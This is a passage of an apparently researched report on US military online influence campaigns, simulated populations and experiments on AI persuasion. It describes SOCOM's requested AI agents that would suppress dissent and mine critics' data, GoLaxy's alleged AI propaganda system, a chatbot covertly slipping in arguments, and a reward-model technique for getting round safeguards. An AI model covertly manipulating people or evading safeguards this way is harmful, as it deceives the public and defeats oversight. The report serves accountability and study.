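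A more basic problem with simulating poorly documented populations is that checking a simulation's accuracy requires surveying the real people, and simulation is most tempting where surveys are impossible. Simulmatics had this problem in Vietnam, where its interviewers could not enter the hamlets that insurgents controlled. A language model will produce answers for a village that no pollster can reach, and they will look as plausible as its answers for Toronto. An analyst could test the model on a similar population that pollsters can reach, but would have to assume that people living under an armed group think and answer as their neighbors do.

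### Evidence of military use

There is little public evidence that armed forces use simulated populations of this kind, and the documented links are mostly to research. DARPA funded SocialSim with messaging campaigns in mind, but its simulations came before today's language models, and DARPA lists the program as complete. DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defense research organization, helped fund the study by Ziems's team, which reached a cautious conclusion about how good the simulations are. The funding suggests that a defense institution wants to know how far it can trust them.

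Commercial interest is easier to document. Simile, a company that grew out of Park's research, has raised $100 million, and investors have valued some of its rivals at around $1 billion. These companies sell mainly to businesses that want quicker and cheaper market research. A company that can test an advertisement on simulated shoppers could also test a political message on simulated voters or foreign audiences, but the investment is not evidence that a military has chosen a message that way.

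If a military starts using simulated populations, it could buy access to a company's ready-made one, as agencies already buy location data. SocialSim's ban on targeting individuals and its double review of human-subjects research were conditions for DARPA's contractors, and would not apply to an agency that bought such access.

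## The Pentagon's online influence campaigns, 2008 to 2026

While DARPA's contractors were trying to simulate what people would post, other parts of the Pentagon were already running influence operations online. Since about 2008 they have used news websites, fake social media accounts and paid advertisements to reach audiences from Iran to Latin America. One campaign tried to turn Filipinos against a Chinese vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic. Outsiders have counted the likes and views these campaigns drew, but there is little public evidence on whether the campaigns changed what people believed or did.

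### The web initiative and its afterlife

US Special Operations Command launched the Trans-Regional Web Initiative around 2008. A contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), ran its foreign-language news sites for readers in the Middle East, Central Asia and South Asia. DiResta (2026) writes in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* that early sites such as Central Asia Online acknowledged their military sponsor.

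By 2013 the Pentagon had ten sites, and opposition in Congress was growing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had criticized the sites as poorly coordinated. A proposal to cut their $19.7 million in funding failed in the House by 238 votes to 185, according to The Durango Herald's *House fails to kill Pentagon’s foreign websites*. Roll Call's *White House Wants to Keep Pentagon Propaganda Websites* (2013) reported that when the Senate took up a similar measure, the White House objected that the Pentagon had no other coordinated way to challenge extremist propaganda online.

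Congress still barred spending on the initiative in the defense law for fiscal 2014, except for $2 million to close it and move some of its capabilities elsewhere in the military, Eurasianet reported. But the ban named only that program. In a memorandum that February, *Guidance on Geographic Combatant Command Online Influence Activities*, Lumpkin (2014) told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that commanders could still conduct MISO on the internet. Regional commands could keep the sites' names and web addresses if they ran the sites themselves and focused them on "operational and tactical objectives".

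The sites appear to have continued under new names. Al-Shorfa became Al-Mashareq, Mawtani became Diyaruna, and Central Asia Online split into three regional outlets. The sites still listed US Central Command as their sponsor, but usually on an "About" page that most people who came across the articles on social media would not have seen.

### The accounts exposed in 2022

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping groups of accounts for deceptive behavior and gave outside researchers some of the data. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined almost 300,000 tweets from 146 accounts, and 83 profiles, pages, groups and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the Twitter accounts belonged to the openly sponsored web initiative, but the study concentrated on the others, which hid their origin.

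The covert accounts used AI-generated faces, posed as independent news outlets and promoted hashtags and petitions. Many attacked Russia, China or Iran. Some spread rumors, including one that Iran had returned the bodies of Afghan refugees with organs missing. Accounts in three of the four regional groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a sign of automation or tight coordination.

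The posts drew little response. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers, and some of the Facebook pages had probably bought their followers. Two videos aimed at Central Asia drew hundreds of thousands of views, but one was a nonpolitical news clip about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert. The two most followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military.

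These figures are good evidence that the exposed accounts failed to build an audience. They are weaker evidence about covert campaigns in general, because the platforms could share only the accounts they had caught, and the clumsiest accounts are probably the easiest to catch.

Neither company publicly said who ran the accounts. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as "presumptive countries of origin", and Meta listed the United States. The researchers found a few links between the open and covert accounts but lacked the technical data to go further. Two years later, a senior Pentagon official told Reuters that the military's internal review had found some of the same accounts.

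### The campaign against a Chinese vaccine

That official was speaking about a secret campaign that the 2022 report had not uncovered. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) reconstructs the campaign through interviews with more than two dozen people, including current and former officials and military contractors.

The campaign began in spring 2020. China was offering struggling countries masks, ventilators and, later, vaccines, while the United States planned to vaccinate Americans first. Chinese officials had also suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the virus to Wuhan. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors in Washington to fight back. One officer involved said that because the United States had done a poor job of sharing vaccines, "what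 was left to us was to throw shade on China's".

Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos online. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Most used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus", and one posted that China's masks, protective equipment and vaccine were fake. Central Command ran its own version in the Middle East and Central Asia, telling Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac, the company whose vaccine later reached the Philippines, said it used no pork materials. Many Islamic authorities held that even vaccines containing pork gelatin would be permissible, because they save lives.

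At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. In the past they might have stopped the campaign, because the Pentagon needed an embassy's approval for psychological operations in peacetime. But in 2019 Secretary of Defense Mark Esper had signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which let commanders bypass the State Department. Reuters reports that Braga advocated the campaign and that Esper's order made it possible, but does not name the official who gave final approval.

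In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook employees had easily identified the military's fake accounts. The military promised to stop spreading COVID-related propaganda but asked Facebook to leave the accounts up, saying that many were used for counterterrorism. Some stayed online, and the campaign continued. Early in 2021, Facebook complained to President Biden's National Security Council, which ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages that spring. Some still appeared through April, and other deceptive posts about COVID continued into the summer.

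Filipinos did not learn who was behind the campaign until June 2024. Their health department then called for an investigation, according to The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024).

### Did it cost lives?

Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether any died because of them. Joel Schectman, one of the reporters, told Democracy Now! that the campaign's impact was impossible to measure.

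By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and almost 24,000 had died of COVID-19. Those numbers do not measure the campaign's effect. Concerns about a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 had already made many Filipinos wary of vaccination, and China's conduct in the South China Sea had made many wary of China. Some of the dead had also fallen ill before March 2021, when the country's first COVID-19 vaccine, Sinovac's, became available.

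The fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total. Even 100,000 would be less than 0.1% of the Philippine population, which suggests that few people saw the posts directly, though posts can spread well beyond an account's followers. If the campaign had led even one Filipino in 10,000 to refuse or delay a vaccine, 11,400 people would have gone unprotected for longer, and no ordinary opinion survey could have detected the change.

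The danger was foreseeable even though the toll is unknown. Sinovac's vaccine was the main one available for about a year, so most people who rejected it had no alternative. Doubts about one vaccine can also spread to others. When Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a fake hepatitis vaccination program to search for Osama bin Laden, the backlash hurt an unrelated polio campaign. A senior officer involved in the Philippine operation admitted to Reuters that "we weren't looking at this from a public health perspective".

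### The review and the legal limits

Facebook's complaints led to an internal Pentagon review in late 2021. The review intensified in 2022 after the Graphika and Stanford report, when Colin Kahl, the under secretary for policy, reportedly told commands to examine their online operations. Besides the vaccine posts, the reviewers found social and political messages that the senior official described as "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective.

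The Pentagon then revoked the parts of Esper's order that let commanders bypass ambassadors, and it restricted messages aimed at broad populations. The reviewers also found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors, and that GDIT had done too little to hide where the fake accounts came from. Hiding their origin better would make the next campaign harder to expose. The Army had reacted similarly to the Camelot scandal by classifying more of its research. In February 2024 GDIT won a $493 million contract to keep providing clandestine influence services.

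Federal law lists MISO among the activities of special operations forces. Congress has added several rules since 2009:

| Year | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The Pentagon may not spend money on propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorizes it. |
| 2019 | The Pentagon may conduct clandestine influence operations, including outside war zones, and must brief the defense committees every quarter. |
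| 2022 | The Pentagon must notify those committees within 48 hours of carrying out a new MISO plan or changing a plan's scope, and must report on all plans every year. |
| 2022 | Clandestine MISO may not be designed to influence American politics, policy, opinion or media. |
| 2022 | The secretary must fully inform the US ambassador before authorizing an information operation meant to have an effect in a country. |

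The 2019 law, which appears in notes to the U.S. Code section *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, classed clandestine military influence as a "traditional military activity" and assigned its oversight to the defense committees. This exempts it from the process for covert action, which normally requires a written finding by the president and a report to the intelligence committees. Lawfare noted that Congress was following the model it had built for military cyber operations. The law already required briefings to the defense committees when the vaccine campaign began, but it is not publicly known whether the committees were told about the campaign.

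The rules on influencing Americans depend largely on an operation's purpose. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes* covers propaganda within the country, and the 2022 ban covers secret operations "designed to influence" Americans. A post written for foreigners would not break the 2022 ban just because Americans saw it, although the Pentagon must have a process to reduce the risk of that happening. Reuters found no evidence that the vaccine campaign targeted Americans.

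None of these provisions requires the military to tell foreigners the truth. The 2010 memorandum that replaced the term "psyops" said the work relied on "truthful information, credibly conveyed" (quoted in The Intercept, 2024). That principle gave little protection, since it did not prevent the posts calling Chinese vaccines fake.

The U.S. Code requires a 48-hour notice to Congress that describes a plan's objectives, target audience, methods, cost and desired outcome. It also requires an annual report covering each plan's objectives, audience, means of distribution and cost, but the report does not have to say whether the plan worked.

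The U.S. Code's *Notifications relating to military operations in the information environment* gives ambassadors a right to know about an operation in advance, but no veto. Notice alone would not have stopped the vaccine campaign, which went ahead even though diplomats knew about it and objected. The Pentagon's revised policy goes further by telling commanders to work closely with diplomats, but a future defense secretary could change it without asking Congress.

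### What the auditors found

In 2018 the Pentagon set up a center to house the teams that conduct military information support operations (MISO) online for its regional commands. *Management Advisory* (Roark 2022), a report from the department's inspector general, found that nine of the 17 steps needed to complete the center were unfinished. Nobody had written the planned handbook for online operations, and the governing doctrine dated from 2014. Two organizations told the inspectors they had not known they were assigned to help.

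The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Special Operations Command Joint Military Information Support Operations* (2023), a later and fuller inspection, found that the center met commanders' basic needs but had no standards for online operations and no way to enforce any. The inspectors blamed the Pentagon's policy and intelligence offices for not providing enough policy or active oversight. They recommended rules for operations that conceal their sponsor and a process for checking their quality. The policy office agreed without saying what it would do, and the intelligence office did not respond, so the inspectors listed the recommendations as unresolved.

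GAO had reported similar problems to Congress in 2021, testifying that the Pentagon had made limited progress on its 2016 strategy for information operations and had problems overseeing them. The published findings of these audits deal mainly with staffing, standards and supervision, and include no estimate of how far any campaign changed its audience's views.

Congress had tried to fill that gap in January 2021 by amending the 2019 law to make the Pentagon choose an office to measure the impact of its information operations. The office had to be independent of the units running those operations. This was a sensible requirement, because advisers in Vietnam had graded the hamlets they were responsible for improving, which left the Army wondering whether it could trust the grades.

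### Seven sites that buy their audience

In April 2026 Sam Biddle of The Intercept identified two newer Pentagon-linked news sites, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News. DiResta, who had helped write the 2022 report, examined how the sites were built and found five more from the same family.

| Site | Languages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Fassel | Arabic | Iran, the Houthis, Hamas, Gulf security |
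| Pishtaz News | Farsi | Iran's military, economy and repression |
| Entorno Diario | Spanish, English, Portuguese | China's role in Latin America |
| Kontur Novosti | Russian | Criticism of the Kremlin, support for Ukraine |
| GlobalWatch | Several, including Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean | Security and defense |
| BlueShift News | English | Space |
| Focus News | Several | Indo-Pacific security, economics and China |

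The sites' web addresses contained codes such as "gc_1" and "gc_3", and hidden labels in their pages marked them as part of a numbered series. DiResta has not identified numbers 2 and 5. Four of the sites and Al-Mashareq, which had named Central Command as its sponsor, shared a Google Tag Manager container, a block of code for managing a site's tracking tools. According to Google's public advertising records, GDIT was running ads for all seven sites and for CENTCOM Citadel, an openly military publication.

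Together, these links strongly suggest that the sites are part of the Pentagon's series of programs. But an advertising account does not show who ordered the work, who edited the articles or which command approved them. DiResta says the contract and the chain of approval are still unknown.

The new sites also disclose less about their sponsor. Al-Fassel and Pishtaz describe themselves as products of a media organization funded by the US government, without mentioning the military. Their social media profiles had no disclosure. Meta flagged several ads for Al-Fassel and Kontur Novosti because the ads lacked a required disclaimer.

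Advertising helped the sites find an audience, which earlier campaigns had struggled to do. Posts from the sites' main accounts on X received more than 67 million views. Entorno Diario's Spanish account received over 56 million of those from 227 posts, or about 247,000 per post. Its English account published similar material and averaged 18 views per post. X has no full public archive of ads, so DiResta inferred that someone had paid to promote the Spanish posts. The inference is convincing because the views came in bursts, with almost none in between, and no large network of accounts was sharing the links.

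### True facts and a hidden sponsor

DiResta recovered 553 Entorno Diario pages published between July 2023 and September 2025. About 70% mentioned China or Chinese entities, and none appeared to portray China's activities in Latin America favorably. DiResta used two language models to help check 42 articles that had been promoted on X. Nearly all the events, quotations and statistics were real. The only major factual error was confusing a Colombian criminal group with a Mexican one.

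The slant came from which facts the editors chose and how they connected them. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because an ambulance had to take her to one farther away. Both facts were true, but the connection was tenuous. The 42 articles were not a random sample, so the low error rate may not hold for the whole site.

Some readers were suspicious. Twenty-four people asked Grok, X's AI chatbot, to check Entorno Diario's claims, and one concluded from its answers that cattle ranching did more than Chinese demand to drive deforestation in Bolivia. A reader of Al-Fassel thought that site was Israeli propaganda. DiResta found only one user who correctly identified the US government as the funder, and Grok never did in the replies she reviewed. Checking whether claims are true does little to expose a hidden sponsor when the facts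 are accurate.

This makes the newer sites harder to judge than the vaccine campaign. They rely far less on falsehood, and they no longer seem to use fake supporters, as the 2022 network did. But a reader who does not know that the military paid for an article has less reason to ask what its editors left out.

### Views are not persuasion

A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, not that the person read it, and 56 million views could come from far fewer people who each saw many posts. Likes and retweets of the 2022 network's posts at least recorded a reaction, but people also like posts they already agree with.

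Paid advertising makes it easier to compare audiences with and without a campaign, because the buyer chooses where ads appear. Kontur Novosti's ads, for example, targeted particular regions of Ukraine. Its operators could have picked regions at random, advertised in half of them and surveyed residents in all of them.

The main obstacle is that the effects may be small. Suppose 40% of an audience distrusts Chinese investment, and the ads raise this to 41%. Researchers who assigned individuals at random would have to survey about 38,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the ads raised distrust by five points, about 1,500 people in each group would be enough. Assigning whole regions would require larger surveys in both cases. Counting views is far cheaper, but a commander cannot use view counts to judge whether a campaign was worth its cost or its risk of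 exposure.

### The military's case

The military justifies these operations by pointing to its rivals. In testimony that Roark quotes, a defense intelligence officer told Congress that Russia fights for "information dominance" as intensely in peacetime as in war, and that China sees cyberspace as ideal for influence and deception. According to a US Justice Department complaint, Chinese intelligence operatives created fake accounts to spread the story that the coronavirus came from an American army laboratory. If Washington waits for every embassy to approve a reply, a false story may spread unanswered for weeks. The Intercept reported in 2024 that the Army had failed to staff its psychological operations units while the Pentagon struggled against Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation.

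This argument supports being able to answer quickly, but only weakly supports using fake accounts. The United States could have rebutted the laboratory story under its own name, and the posts about pork gelatin did nothing to rebut it. One former State Department official complained that "we're stooping lower than the Chinese". Rivals' activity also does not show that American campaigns reduce its effects, which would have to be tested separately.

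Weak disclosure is easier to defend in a country such as Iran, where writing for or reading a site labeled as American military could be dangerous. That reasoning applies much less to a Spanish-language site about Chinese mining and infrastructure in Latin America.

### The defense bills of 2025 and 2026

The defense bill that Congress completed in December 2025 ordered a study of Russian and Chinese influence operations, including those in the Western Balkans, according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). The bill also provided for a database of companies that support the Pentagon's clandestine activities. In the House version, the House Armed Services Committee said the database would help the department assess risks and keep operations from interfering with each other. The database could also help with the weak control of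 contractors that the internal review found, but it would track the companies rather than what they publish.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets that year's House and Senate bills as largely an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy. But several House proposals on influence would help the military act faster. Amendments prepared for the House Armed Services Committee in June 2026 would replace the name MISO in one part of the law with "Psychological and Cognitive Warfare" and order a study on letting colonels and Navy captains approve tactical information operations. Another amendment would request a briefing on AI tools for mapping local opinion and forecasting how populations will behave, because existing "human terrain" tools are slow and imprecise.

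The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would also repeal a briefing requirement that the committee considers outdated, on how the Pentagon plans to counter adversaries' information operations. It would keep the quarterly briefings on the Pentagon's own operations. Another amendment would have Special Operations Command report on whether its training exercises can measure the effectiveness of operations that do not use physical force. That report would be due in March 2027, more than six years after Congress told the Pentagon to put an independent office in charge of measuring the impact of its influence operations.

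## AI that writes and targets persuasion

In 2025, US Special Operations Command was looking for AI that could write messages, answer critics and rehearse campaigns on simulated audiences. Leaked documents from a Chinese company describe a similar system already in use. Experiments show that a few minutes' conversation with a chatbot can move political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, but the researchers paid people to take part. When a chatbot slipped arguments into ordinary chats for eight weeks, its users' opinions barely moved.

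### What the Pentagon asked for

In August 2025, The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* described technologies that Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years, including a system of AI agents, each with its own role, to "increase the scale of influence operations". The agents would collect online posts, assess the situation and reply with messages that served the operation's aims. They would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and write material that friendly messages could cite. If someone tried to discredit the messages, the agents would access that person's "profiles, networks, and systems" and use what they found to write messages more likely to persuade that person. "Systems" could cover more than public posts.

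The command also wanted to test campaigns on AI replicas of individuals and groups, using "comprehensive models of entire societies". Current simulated populations are too unreliable for that, especially for countries with little text online. If similar models write the messages and simulate the audience, the tests may favor messages that work better on language models than on people.

A spokesman for the command said that Pentagon policy requires humans to oversee AI and make the decisions, and that these operations do not target the American public. But the command wanted automation because events online move too fast for service members to keep up. If an officer had to approve every reply, the system would be much slower, so in practice officers might approve only a campaign's general aims.

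RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) summarizes a report based on expert interviews and a workshop. RAND found that military influence staff already write messages, study audiences and run social media campaigns, and that AI would mainly let them do this faster and on a larger scale. But the Pentagon had no department-wide plan. Units bought tools piecemeal, staff were unsure what they had authority to do, and there were no standard criteria for judging the tools. RAND also warned that one quick way of buying AI, which is exempt from several federal contracting rules, can reduce transparency.

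RAND concluded that AI could "dramatically improve" the analysis, planning and assessment of influence activities. AI may improve staff productivity that much, but RAND's interviews cannot show whether AI-assisted campaigns persuade more people.

Experts disagreed about whether the Pentagon should build such systems. William Marcellino of RAND told The Intercept that China and Russia already use AI for large-scale influence campaigns, and that countering them probably requires AI on a similar scale. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, said that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective". Brooking worried that officers who know little about a country would rely on a model that produces the answers they want.

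### What GoLaxy's documents show

The best-known evidence of a Chinese system comes from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, found 399 pages of them, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). *The New York Times* first reported on the documents on August 5, 2025, and Vanderbilt has since archived them.

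*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces GoLaxy's products for monitoring public opinion to 2009. The documents describe a newer "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that could follow political events, choose targets and produce content in response. The AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy GoPro* lists campaigns in which the company allegedly used it. In 2020, GoLaxy reportedly monitored 180,000 Twitter accounts as part of an effort to answer critics of Hong Kong's new National Security Law. In 2022 and 2023, it reportedly used fake Facebook accounts to amplify praise for China's Zero Covid policy. The company had also built profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders, according to DiMolfetta's *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda*.

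GoLaxy denies much of this. A representative said that the company provides business intelligence and has not built a bot network or tools to profile individuals psychologically, according to a note on Benson and Goldstein's essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). According to the firm's documents, it has worked for Chinese intelligence and military clients (Benson, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, 2026). But Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control.

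The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted clients to believe it could do, but weaker evidence that the system worked, because a company selling propaganda software has reason to exaggerate. The 2020 campaign also came more than two years before ChatGPT, so any effect it had is weak evidence of what today's language models can do. Platforms could provide better evidence by finding the fake accounts from the documents on their own services and measuring who responded to them.

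| System | Requested or advertised | Built | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Operations Command's AI agents | Reply to posts, target critics, rehearse campaigns | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| US Army's Ghost Machine | Deceive and influence enemy soldiers | Yes, according to RAND | No example in RAND's summary |
| GoLaxy's GoPro | Monitor politics, profile people, write and spread messages | Yes, according to its documents; the company denies key parts | Allegedly in Hong Kong and Taiwan; the company denies it |

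### How far a conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

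In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, the average set-up moved opinion 9.4 points more than the control did. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points.

A companion study in *Nature* tested chatbots before three national elections. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. The effects were smaller in the United States, possibly because voters there already had firm views of both candidates.

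Part of AI's persuasive effect lasts. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports a figure of about a third for the *Nature* study. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

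Those human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI beat every group, and it beat the debaters by 4.6 points even though they had helped choose the issues and prepared for hours. Its advantage seems to have come from speed and length. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

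Influence operations often rely on short posts and comments, which leave little room for an AI's long replies. An AI could still write to far more people than a human team could, but each message might be no more persuasive than a skilled human's.

### What made the models persuasive, and less accurate

The *Science* study varied the models and their instructions separately, which makes it possible to compare what each change added.

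| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, probably of similar size but trained differently after the first stage | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The third change is important for governance. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with little computing power could use this technique to get around the safeguards on leading companies' models. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the test does not show that an operator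 could use the technique without relying on those companies.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across the study, an AI fact-checker that the team had compared with human professionals rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, suspects that a model pushed for more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing claims.

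Made-up claims do not seem to be what makes AI persuasive. In one test, a model told to use fabricated information made slightly more false claims but was not measurably more persuasive. In the 2026 contest with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell which speakers were making things up. So a military would gain little by ordering its AI to lie, but it could spread falsehoods without noticing if it ordered the AI only to persuade. Accuracy alone would not make a campaign fair, either. The Pentagon's site Entorno Diario, for example, used mostly accurate facts to slant its coverage.

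### Opinions and actions

Commanders often want people to do something, such as report a bomb or stay away from a militia. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could persuade British adults to act, with 14,779 participants. After a conversation with an AI, people were 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people in a control group.

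The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. In the second of two experiments, fact-heavy arguments were among the best of eight strategies at changing opinions but produced the smallest increase in signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while it won signatures mainly from people who already did. A campaign that fails to convert opponents could therefore still mobilize sympathizers.

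Signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, while an Afghan who informs on a neighbor might be killed for it. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade people to take that kind of risk.

### How much personal targeting adds

SCL Group, a British contractor that sold target audience analysis to governments and militaries, did much to spread the belief that psychological targeting works. Its offshoot Cambridge Analytica, which worked on American campaigns, claimed to hold thousands of facts about every adult in the country and to tailor messages to voters' personalities. In 2018 journalists revealed that it had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles, mostly without the users' knowledge.

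In October 2020, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported that the company had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some SCL staff also doubted the models. The regulator's findings undercut the company's claims, but it investigated the use of personal data and did not measure the advertisements' effect on votes.

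Academic research gave the idea better support. According to Scientific American, the experiments in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) reached more than 3.5 million people. Advertisements matched to a person's psychological profile drew 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones. But these increases are relative, and clicks and purchases are usually rare. If 10 people in 10,000 click on an ordinary advertisement, a 40% increase means 14 do. It may also be far easier to change which product people buy than which side they support.

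Tests with language models have mostly found that tailoring messages brings small benefits. In the *Science* study, researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and party. This made messages 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports a modest gain. When researchers matched a politician's messages to people's ideology, the amount people would donate out of $100 changed by about $2 with a sizable difference in how liberal they were.

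*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that most scholars accept that targeted messaging works, although some doubt that different groups respond very differently to the same message. The results above concern what an AI says once it has someone's attention, but personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to approach. For example, an operator who wants to recruit protesters could buy data to find people who already sympathize, and the petition experiments suggest that these people are the easiest to influence. GoLaxy's alleged profiles and the command's plan to study its critics could also help an operator intimidate people, which none of these experiments tested.

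### Persuasion outside the experiment

Volunteers in these studies were paid to talk about politics, and most stayed to the end. Pay was not their only reason for staying, since volunteers in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but stayed for seven on average. But a stranger on social media has no reason to start such a conversation.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot in conditions closer to ordinary use. First, 3,160 registered voters in three American states spent four weeks getting used to an assistant built for the study. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one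 openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden arguments shifted answers by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by an estimated 21. The 1-point estimate is consistent with no change.

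One reason was that the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Even among people the arguments did reach, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a full argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

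The experiment is most relevant to a company that secretly alters its own chatbot. A military would usually have to approach people through unfamiliar accounts, which is probably harder. But the researchers kept their chatbot restrained and did not train it for persuasion, so a determined operator's chatbot might be more persuasive.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a campaign using chatbots would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. These figures include the cost of getting people's attention. The paper also warns that ordinary campaigning is much easier to expand, because few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot. Later models have proved more persuasive, which would lower the cost per voter, but campaigns would still need to find people willing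 to talk to a chatbot.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content can reach a hundred times more people than typical content, but hardly any message is a hundred times more persuasive. Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of 1,000 people by ten points each, and an advertisement shifts those of a million people by a tenth of a point. The advertisement has ten times the total effect. By this reasoning, the Pentagon's ability to buy tens of millions of views may matter more than whether an AI writes the posts.

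The experiments also gave each participant only one persuader. A voter in Taiwan who reads Beijing's arguments will also hear from local parties, journalists and friends. Much of the effect could cancel out if both sides use equally persuasive AI, but it could be larger if only one side can afford it or if people use one side's chatbot far more. A useful next experiment would expose each participant to opposing chatbots over several weeks.

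An AI may persuade people more effectively when it hides its intent to do so. In a test with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a label identifying the speaker as an AI made almost no difference, while a notice that the AI intended to persuade reduced its persuasive effect by about seven points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that labels should state the speaker's purpose. Such a notice would not make people immune, since many participants in the *Nature* study changed their views even though they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. A separate test is needed to find out whether naming a military sponsor would have a similar effect.

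### Fake crowds

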